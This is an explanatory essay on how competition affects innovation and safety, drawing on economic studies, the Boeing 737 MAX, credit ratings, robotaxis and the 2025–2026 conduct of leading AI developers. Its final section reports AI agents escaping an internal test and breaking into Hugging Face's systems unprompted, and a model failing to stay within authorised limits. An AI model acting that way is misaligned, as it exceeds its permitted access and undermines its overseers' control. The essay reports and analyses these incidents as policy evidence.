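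How much the firm behind benefits from copying also matters. If that benefit were 40 percent of its estimated size, two equal firms would innovate about 11 percent faster than one. With no such benefit, the market would be much more like a patent race. Both firms would compete hard at first, and the leader would try hardest when its rival was one step behind. A firm seven steps behind would give up, and the leader would then slow down. At the estimated level of copying, the leader instead slows down as its rival approaches, because losing the lead is only a temporary setback.

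Both firms improved their chips slightly more in quarters that followed a wider gap, but the relationship is not statistically significant for either firm. Many race models instead predict less effort when the gap is wide.

The evidence that Intel would have innovated faster without AMD is indirect. AMD was in the market throughout the period, so the result depends on Goettler and Gordon's estimates of what innovation cost and earned. The estimated effect is also small. Removing AMD from the model raises Intel's rate of innovation by 4.2 percent, but the fitted model already overstates Intel's actual rate by about 7 percent. Some of this error may cancel out when two simulated markets are compared, but the study is better evidence that a rival needn't speed a firm up than that AMD slowed Intel down.

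### British industries

Aghion, Bloom and their co-authors compared 17 industries instead of modelling one, using data on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange from 1973 to 1994. The industries averaged about 18 firms each, so most were not duopolies. The firms sold products such as cars, steel and textiles year after year, so there was no single prize.

The researchers measured innovation by the number of patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited. They measured competition by profit margins after the cost of capital, treating a low average margin as a sign of strong competition. The curve they fitted is an inverted U, with patenting highest at an average margin of about 5 percent. On that curve, patenting is 36 percent below its peak at a margin of 10 percent, where competition is weak, and 31 percent below it at 1 percent, where competition is strong.

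To test whether competition was the cause, Aghion and colleagues used privatisations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market and decisions by Britain's competition authority. These policies affected industries at different times, for reasons that had little to do with innovation. When they estimated the curve using these policies, it was almost the same.

The paper explains this with a version of the model behind the laboratory experiment on level firms. In that model, stronger competition speeds up level firms and slows down a firm that is behind. In the paper's version, competition also changes how much of the time firms are level. The table applies the paper's formulas to two firms, assuming that a leader's profit is 1, there is no discounting, and a firm that is behind can copy its rival at a rate of 0.5 a year without doing any research.

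| Profit of each level firm | Research rate of each level firm | Research rate of a firm behind | Share of time level | Innovations per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 (weak competition) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 45% | 1.108 |
| 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 33% | 1.155 |
| 0 (full competition) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 29% | 1.146 |

When competition is weak, the two firms are often level, so more competition raises total innovation by making level firms hurry. As competition grows, one firm soon gets ahead and the other takes longer to catch up. One firm is then ahead most of the time, and because competition discourages research in that state, total innovation falls.

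The rise and fall are much smaller in the model than in the data. Innovation varies by about 4 percent in this example, and by at most about 9 percent with other settings that produce an inverted U. If patents are roughly proportional to innovations, the theory explains the shape of the British curve but not how large the rise and fall are.

### Did level industries innovate more?

Aghion and colleagues measured how level an industry was by comparing its firms' productivity, or output relative to all inputs. They calculated how far each firm fell short of the most productive firm in its industry, the frontier firm, and averaged these gaps. They described industries whose average gap was below the median as "neck-and-neck".

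These industries patented more at every level of competition, and their inverted U was steeper. Both results fit the idea that close rivals push each other harder. But the median gap was 51 percent, so a typical firm in a "neck-and-neck" industry could be only half as productive as the best one. The study compares more and less unequal industries, so it provides little evidence about two exactly equal firms.

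Gaps were also wider in industries with more competition, as the theory predicts. If competition is the cause, two firms that start level may not stay level for long, because each tries so hard to get ahead.

### Challenges to the inverted U

*Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, argues that the data points look more like a curve that rises and then flattens out. That shape would mean that extra competition eventually stops helping innovation but doesn't harm it. The original researchers had fitted a quadratic curve, which can't level off without turning down.

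In the preprint *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, Gelman (2025) then refitted the data with a curve that could either flatten or fall. The result was still an inverted U, with a probability of over 99 percent that patenting first rises and then falls. This assumes that the curve has the same shape in every industry. The preprint's first version, *Reanalysis of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), adds that the fitted curves explain very little of the variation in patenting, and questions whether patents are a good measure of innovation.

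American data give a different result from the British study. Hashmi (2013) used changes in exchange rates to identify the effect of competition on listed manufacturers, and found that more competition went with slightly less innovation. Hashmi could explain both countries' results with a modified version of the theory in which British industries are more neck-and-neck than American ones, and found some support for this in the data. Differences between the samples might also be responsible.

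Goettler and Gordon object to the theory itself, in which a leader never does research because its rival would automatically copy its previous step. In their model, leaders do research, and do more when competition is stronger. The inverted U disappears for nondurable goods. For durable goods, even a firm that is behind speeds up when the two firms' products become closer substitutes.

### Hard disks: from a dozen firms to three

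Between 1996 and 2016, mergers and exits reduced the world's hard disk makers from about a dozen to three. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) estimates a model of how these firms chose to innovate, merge or leave. The firms differed in productivity and competed for continuing sales, not for one prize.

Lecture notes on *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* list three difficulties with studying such an industry: there are few firms and mergers to learn from, the industry keeps changing, and the same model parameters may produce several equilibria in which firms behave differently. Igami and Uetake avoid the last problem by having the firms in their model move one at a time in random order.

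The hard disk study found that innovation rises with competition and then levels off, in a pattern that varies with the year and the firm's productivity. In Lee and Wilde's patent race, by contrast, every extra rival makes the discovery arrive sooner. The hard disk results suggest that moving from very few firms to slightly more matters most, but the industry never fell to two firms in this period, so the study's implications for a duopoly come from its model rather than from observation.

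The conclusions about mergers have changed more between versions of the paper than the plateau has. Igami and Uetake's 2015 draft suggested that a stricter policy could reduce welfare, while their 2016 draft recommended blocking mergers at five or fewer firms. In a seminar summary of the paper, Igami reports that the usual rule of blocking mergers once three or fewer firms remain is about right. These recommendations also depend on prices and costs, so even the final one doesn't mean that three firms innovate fastest.

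Igami (2013), in a preliminary draft of *Offshoring as Process Innovation*, estimates that a hard disk maker had more reason to move production to cheaper countries as more of its rivals did so. This resembles Lee and Wilde's result that a faster rival makes a firm go faster, although Igami studies cost-cutting rather than invention.

Igami's *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2020) covers the same industry from 1981 to 1998 and starts from two opposing incentives. A firm has reason to delay a new product because it will take sales from the firm's older one, and reason to hurry because a rival may release first. The simplest patent-race models include only the incentive to hurry, because their firms have nothing to sell until one of them wins.

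### Which patent-race predictions hold?

The prediction that a rival makes a firm faster holds only under some conditions. Competition made firms faster up to a point in Britain and in the hard disk industry, but not in the processor market, the only real duopoly of the three. None of these studies observed two firms maximising their joint profit, so the available baselines, a firm on its own or an industry with weaker competition, only approximate that case.

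There is better evidence that close rivals do more research than distant ones. The British comparison and the laboratory races in which progress was certain both support this. But something else may make firms in an industry both evenly matched and innovative, and Intel and AMD did not show this pattern.

Whether models predict that a follower gives up depends on how easily it can catch up. AMD kept investing through years when Intel was well ahead, and Goettler and Gordon's model suggests that a firm in AMD's position would eventually have stopped if being behind had given it no advantage in catching up. This fits Fudenberg and colleagues' theory of when followers stay in a race.

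All of these firms earned money from one product after another, so none of the studies tests a race for a single prize. The studies are most relevant to AI developers that release a series of systems and learn from each other's work. These developers also sell in a market that is still growing quickly, and in Goettler and Gordon's model two firms are faster than one under that condition. If the first firm to reach some level of capability could shut its rival out permanently, Loury's model would be a better guide than the history of processors or hard disks.

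## Observation: does rivalry make real duopolists less careful?

Makers of processors and disks can race each other without endangering anyone. Researchers who want to find out whether rivals also take less care need to study industries in which haste can hurt people or spoil the work.

### Boeing and Airbus

Boeing and Airbus build nearly all of the world's large passenger jets. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing answered in August 2011 with the 737 MAX. The companies were close rivals overall, but Boeing was behind on this product.

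An industry analyst estimated that a new plane would have cost Boeing about $10 billion, while putting new engines on the existing 737 would cost about $3 billion. Both estimates are cited in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Boeing chose the new engines. They were larger than the old ones and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air.

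On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off and killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, false readings triggered it four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed after six minutes and killed 157.

The House committee's staff found several decisions that put cost or schedule ahead of caution:

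- In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the plane's electronics.
- In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a computed airspeed reading to check against the measured one, partly because of its cost.
- Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule.

Pilot training mattered even more. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would save airlines money. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each plane if the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes, with an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

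This gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS. In 2013 its employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a new function might mean more certification work and more training. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours after managers approved the change, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know that MCAS had been made more powerful.

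Boeing also had evidence that pilots might not react in time. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or their pilots about the test.

### How much of this was due to Airbus?

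Rivalry explains the timing of the MAX well, and it probably explains the promise to Southwest too. An airline that can buy from Airbus can more easily demand cheap training than one with no alternative. But putting new engines on an old plane needn't be dangerous. Airbus did the same with the A320neo, which entered service in January 2016 and has not had a similar pair of crashes.

The dependence on one sensor is harder to blame on competition with Airbus. The second sensor was already on the plane, and after the crashes Boeing changed the software to use both. The House committee found that when the project's chief engineer approved the 2016 change, he didn't know that MCAS used only one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or about the 10-second test. This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team knowingly accepts more danger to improve its chance of winning.

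Boeing also had money for safety despite the competition. Between 2013 and 2019 it spent $60.5 billion on dividends and share buybacks, about six times the estimated cost of developing a new plane. Critics trace its emphasis on profit to its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, long before Airbus launched the A320neo, so Boeing could have had the same priorities without rivals.

Regulation failed as well. The FAA let Boeing employees check parts of the design on its behalf, and 39 percent of respondents to a 2016 company survey felt undue pressure. In a draft review after the Lion Air crash, the FAA found no breach of its rules. FAA managers had also overruled their own experts on lightning protection for another Boeing plane, the 787, so the weakness wasn't limited to the MAX.

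Errors outside Boeing contributed to the Lion Air crash. On the plane's previous flight, MCAS had activated in the same way, and a third pilot in the cockpit helped the crew switch off power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The captain didn't record this, so the next crew didn't know about it.

The case gives good evidence that rivalry added to the pressure on schedule and training, but much weaker evidence that it caused the fatal design. The committee studied only one aircraft programme and did not compare it with a similar programme that had no rival.

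### A third credit-rating agency

Credit ratings offer a better comparison, because competition increased more in some industries than in others. A rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, on a scale from AAA down to D. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business for decades. They rated almost every American corporate bond, so they were close to equals. Borrowers pay for their ratings and want them to be high, but the investors who use them for free want accuracy.

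Then a third agency, Fitch, grew from issuing fewer than one in ten ratings in the median industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used data from 1995 to 2006 to test whether S&P and Moody's ratings got worse where Fitch grew more. They measured competition by Fitch's share of the ratings in each industry and year. All their comparisons of rating levels that include controls account for fixed differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in a given year.

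Ratings rose with competition. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), the average company's rating was 0.19 steps higher, as if one company in five had moved up a step, for example from A− to A. After controlling for each company's finances and usual rating, the effect fell to about one company in nine and was significant only at the 10 percent level. The increase was larger for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

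The higher ratings also contained less information, which suggests that they didn't simply reflect safer borrowers. Investors demand higher interest on riskier bonds, so a good rating should go with a low interest rate. This link was about a third weaker in an industry where Fitch's share was high (the 75th percentile) than in one where it was low (the 25th).

Ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default within three years. The table shows a lower-rated company's likelihood of default divided by a higher-rated company's. Companies rated BBB− or above are investment grade, and the rest are speculative.

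| Fitch's share of ratings | Speculative against investment grade | B+ against BBB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low (13%) | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| Median | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| High (31%) | 2.2 | 1.5 |

These ratios rest on few events. The sample had only 186 defaults with the necessary data, 40 of them by companies with investment-grade ratings.

### Did Fitch cause the decline?

Fitch chose where to expand, so something else about those industries may have affected their ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested several possibilities. Fitch's share had almost no relation to an industry's profits, debt or number of ratings, so it didn't just grow in booming industries. Defaults weren't harder to predict from company accounts where Fitch had a large share. The individual bonds that Fitch rated tended to have lower ratings from the other two agencies, which would hide a rise in ratings rather than cause one.

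Becker and Milbourn also predicted Fitch's growth from its 1995 share alone, assuming it would grow fastest where it had started small. Ratings still rose with the predicted share. The estimated effects were much larger than before and varied widely, and they advise against relying on the size of these estimates.

*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) used the same measure of competition, Fitch's market share, and found no relation between it and rating levels after controlling for unobserved industry effects. This weakens the case that competition inflated ratings, so the argument that competition made ratings worse depends more on the evidence that they became less informative.

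Ratings of governments suggest that it matters who the new rival is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that, between 2000 and 2016, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS seems to have been relatively lenient, and tighter regulation reduced the temptation to win business with lenient ratings.

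Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is reputation. An agency that keeps its standards may lose a customer today, but its reputation brings in business later. That reputation is worth less if the agency has to share the later business with a new rival. The same reasoning applies to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, in which a firm holds back only because its future profits are worth protecting.

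This evidence concerns a move from two rivals to three. Going from one to two may have the opposite effect. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, which found that ratings of insurance companies improved in quality after S&P entered a market where A.M. Best had been the only agency. So the evidence from ratings doesn't show that two firms are less careful than one. Becker and Milbourn conclude that reputation works best when competition is modest.

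### Racing to publish a protein's structure

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Several teams may work on the same protein, and the first to publish gets most of the credit. Unlike duopolists, these teams have no customers and set no prices, and there may be more than two of them.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model a team that chooses how long to work on a structure. More time makes the result better but increases the risk that another team will publish first. A simplified version with invented numbers shows the tradeoff. Let the quality of the work after t years be 1 − e^(−t), and suppose the team discounts the future at rate r. A rival publishes first with probability m per year, and the team then publishes at once but loses a share L of the value of its work. The team should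 stop when the proportional gain in quality from more time falls to r + mL. At that point the quality is

1/(1 + r + mL).

The table uses a discount rate of 10 percent.

| Chance per year that a rival publishes first | Share of value lost | Time spent | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rival | – | 29 months | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 22 months | 0.83 |
| 1 | 20% | 18 months | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 12 months | 0.63 |

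The protein's importance doesn't appear in the formula because a team working on an important structure has more to lose by being late but also more to gain from doing the work well. Importance lowers quality only by attracting more rivals, which raises m. In Hill and Stein's model, the most promising projects are therefore the most rushed and have the lowest quality.

The data fit this prediction. Hill and Stein compared structures by their scientific potential, estimated from what was known in advance. Structures with higher potential drew more competitors, took less time and scored worse on the archive's objective measures of quality. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

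Important proteins might also be harder to study, which could lower quality without any race. Hill and Stein therefore looked separately at scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first. The link between a protein's potential and rushed, low-quality work was weaker among them than among other scientists. Difficulty alone should have affected both groups about equally. This comparison makes the study the strongest evidence here that rivalry lowers quality, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

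A draft of a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that the winners of such races get more attention but the losers are only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. In the formula, L is well below 1, yet teams still rush. Sharing the prize more evenly between two AI developers might therefore reduce haste without removing it.

### Waymo and Cruise

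Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, and Cruise, which General Motors controlled, ran rival driverless taxi services in San Francisco. On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed both to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. The two companies now had the same permissions, though their cars may not have driven equally well.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

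Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It found that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In November 2024 Cruise admitted sending federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Cruise had been expanding quickly into other cities, perhaps partly to beat Waymo. But Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its response to the crash, blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and a hostile attitude to regulators. A company could have all these problems without a rival. Waymo faced the same rivalry and kept its permits. Two firms and one serious accident are too few to tell how much rivalry contributed.

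After Cruise's failure, General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, while Waymo continued to expand. That outcome should encourage companies to be careful, since an accident can cause them to lose the market to a rival.

### When buyers can see the difference

Car makers compete on safety partly because independent organisations publish crash-test results. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, introduced a test in which the front corner on a car's driver's side hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. Of the first 11 cars tested, all luxury or near-luxury models, only three earned one of the top two ratings. Manufacturers then redesigned many of their cars to do better.

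Manufacturers didn't always improve the side that nobody was testing. In a study published in 2016, the Institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had the top rating on the driver's side. Only one performed well enough to earn that rating on the passenger side, so some of the manufacturers had evidently designed for the test.

The car market has many sellers, and the Institute tested cars from all of them, so the study doesn't include a less competitive market for comparison. A monopolist might also have improved its cars to avoid lawsuits or stricter regulation. The study is better evidence that published ratings direct a firm's effort than that rivalry increases it. Still, a manufacturer with a poor rating has more to lose if customers can buy a competitor's safer car.

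### Why the cases differ

In Tsoy's model of AI products, competition raises spending on safety because the firm responsible for an accident bears its cost. The real cases suggest that whether competition has this effect depends on what the people who reward a firm can see, what they want, and when the firm bears the cost.

| Case | Who rewards the firm or team | What they can judge at the time | Who is harmed first |
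| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 737 MAX | Airlines | Price, fuel use and training costs | Passengers and crew |
| Credit ratings | Borrowers | How high the rating is | Investors |
| Protein structures | Journals and other scientists | Who finished first, and measures of quality | Later users of the structure |
| Robotaxis | Passengers | Price and the quality of the ride | People in or near the car |
| Crash tests | Car buyers | Published ratings | People in the car |

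Making quality visible isn't enough to keep rivals careful. The Protein Data Bank publishes measures of quality for every structure, but teams still hurry because being first matters so much. Borrowers might prefer an inflated rating even if they knew how accurate it was. Car buyers, by contrast, benefit directly from a safer car. Becker and Milbourn point to a similar contrast between rating agencies and the analysts who make forecasts about company shares. Competition seems to improve the analysts' work. The investors who use the forecasts pay for them indirectly and soon find out whether they were right, whereas an agency may rate a bond 10 or 20 years before it falls due.

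Liability also works less well when the harm is rare or slow to appear. Boeing's share price was $383 a few weeks before the first MAX crash and $440 nine days before the second, so the first crash alone did little to make investors demand more care. The large costs came later, when regulators grounded the plane after the second crash and Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge. The threat of such a penalty can't deter managers from taking a risk they don't know about, such as the one in MCAS.

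None of these failures ruined the rival. Airbus could keep selling planes after regulators grounded the MAX, and Waymo could keep carrying passengers after Cruise lost its permits. These cases are therefore a better guide to everyday errors by AI developers than to a disaster that would ruin both rivals.

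## The leading AI developers as a test, 2025 to 2026

The leading AI companies fit the race models better than aircraft makers or rating agencies do, though not perfectly. In 2026 some announced that they were slowing down, so researchers can now compare their conduct with the theory.

### Are there two leaders, and are they equal?

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and the two companies are now close rivals. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames their split for a race towards ever more powerful models. The table uses figures from a Mint article written just before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, and from *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026), a commentary written two weeks after the listing.

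| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue in 2025 | About $5 billion | $13 billion |
| Expected revenue in 2026 | $53 billion | $35 billion |
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion at its listing | $1.3 trillion in a private funding round |

Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI leaves out the share that the cloud companies keep. This difference could explain the whole gap in expected 2026 revenue only if cloud companies kept about a third of everything Anthropic sold. So Anthropic is probably ahead, but by less than the table shows.

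The companies have different businesses and costs. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users and sells advertising, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Pejic puts Anthropic's share of business spending on direct access to language models at 55 percent, a figure from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, although their accounting differs here too.

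The two developers are closer in the capability of their models than in their finances. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one capabilities index and counted 17 changes at the top of that index between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay in first place was about seven weeks. Mint reports that on MirrorCode, a test of long programming tasks, a model Anthropic had offered since July still beat the one OpenAI released in October. The two developers are therefore equal mainly in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, where one team is ahead at any moment but neither is favoured in advance.

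OpenAI and Anthropic also compete on price. OpenAI has offered businesses discounts to undercut Anthropic, and OpenAI's revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter. If the findings of the experiment by Aghion and colleagues apply here, a price war would give both companies more reason to hurry.

Commentators disagree about which two companies lead. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay from September 2026, Alberto expects other developers to struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Pejic thinks the race is now between Anthropic and Google, because Google makes its own chips and can pay for research from its other businesses, while OpenAI depends on investors. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It claims that the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's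 *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Other developers are not far behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says Chinese models, many of which anyone can download, are in most cases no more than six to 12 months behind American ones. Mint reports that many heavy users of coding agents have begun switching to cheaper models.

The market therefore has two or three leaders and several followers less than a year behind. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would achieve little if a third developer, such as Google, were equally advanced and didn't join.

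### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's safety policy has allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer is less careful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" threshold needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" threshold needs them during development too. If another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area.

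Before lowering the requirements, OpenAI must confirm what the other developer did and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

Two developers that both followed OpenAI's rule couldn't keep undercutting each other on safety, as evenly matched teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Neither could cut its safeguards first, and if one broke the rule, the other would still have to stay more careful than the rule-breaker. But any developer could trigger the rule, not just the closest rival. If both leaders followed it, one careless third company could allow both to cut their safeguards.

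A reasonable argument for the clause is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if criminals can get the same help from another company's model. But OpenAI describes the last condition as a way to avoid a race to the bottom, which suggests it expected pressure from less careful rivals.

OpenAI can also easily override the framework, because its leadership makes the final decisions and can act without the company's safety advisory group. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it rarely specifies how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The clause may not reflect OpenAI's current policy, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

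In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its own commitment by dropping a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader reduces its precautions as its lead shrinks.

Anthropic later offered to slow down if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter critical of the company. Such an offer makes sense in a coordination game. The newsletter objects that Anthropic would never have to keep its promise, because at least one rival was sure to refuse.

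*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for its framework. If true, this could be another sign of pressure, but OpenAI denies it and says the team still exists.

### What the companies slowed down

OpenAI was the first of the two to announce a pause in training. In July 2026 its AI agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face, and that their safeguards had been reduced so that OpenAI could test their full abilities.

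In August OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, could be dangerous in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as its first model at the Critical threshold. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at that threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are adequate, so the halt could be short. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

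A longer interruption followed in late September, when OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Reuters reported that it also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back and adds that new safety requirements are slowing its releases. One requirement is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing.

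Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive argues that the industry needs to slow down but rejects a complete halt. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. The company said it would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving over 100 more.

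Smaller research projects and sales continue during the delay. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, but Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November.

A six-week delay is almost as long as the median stay at the top of Epoch's index, so Anthropic could lose first place. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, Amodei calls the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

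But Anthropic is slowing down from a much faster pace. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much improvement as 92 weeks at the old pace, or 77 percent more than in the whole previous year.

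### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei's main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better one, which helps build the next. Anthropic has started an experiment to slow this process. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research can continue. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days after a large improvement in capability.

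The waiting period limits how many generations of models a developer can build in a year. If each new model helped build the next and training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow about 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. Training does take time, so a 14-day wait is unlikely to slow today's development much. It would matter more if AI reduced the time between models from months to weeks.

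The rule has gaps even if Anthropic follows it strictly. The previous model can still help with capability research during the wait. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research, which often overlaps with capability research.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on the same day as Amodei's essay, proposes limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, much like the moving safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

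OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely next words, so lower is better. OpenAI has started publishing its progress on this measure. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of progress a week earlier.

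A shared measure would help developers check whether a rival was keeping to a limit. It would also show them exactly how close they were to each other. Knowing this is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but real developers, unlike the teams in that model, can respond to what they see.

### Did one company's pause lead to the other's?

OpenAI's pauses in August and September were a test of whether Anthropic was in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, because a rival's pause is a reason to pause too only in a coordination game.

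Anthropic's behaviour was mixed. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, around the time that OpenAI stopped training its best models, and two more models in November. But it delayed its next pretraining run. Tech Trenches found the delay in Anthropic's filing with regulators on 26 October, before its listing, in which the company wrote that it had "recently" decided on a delay of more than a month. Anthropic probably made that decision after OpenAI's first pause, and perhaps after the second.

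This is some evidence for the coordination game, because Anthropic gave up part of a chance to pull ahead. However, the two companies may have slowed down for the same reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) urged every developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and acknowledged similar but milder incidents at Anthropic. A company could learn from such an incident that its own systems were more dangerous than it had thought, and slow down even if its rival hadn't.

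Google's response is also hard to interpret. It has released four new models since mid-October. It may have been taking advantage of its rivals' restraint, or it may have released models it had already trained while delaying the next, as Anthropic did. Alberto reports that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's September proposal.

The quickest response was to a promise that required a smaller sacrifice than a pause. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to letting in embedded evaluators, independent experts with almost the same access as employees. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* quotes Altman as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier".

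Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This resembles the case of car makers and crash tests, with recruits in place of customers. Pressure from recruits could work even if there were no disaster to fear, but only for practices they know and care about.

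He admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up everyone else. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that Anthropic therefore encourages two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best practices are far from adequate, the race to improve them doesn't make up for the race to superintelligence. No company can test this on its own record, because nobody knows how fast the others would have gone without Anthropic.

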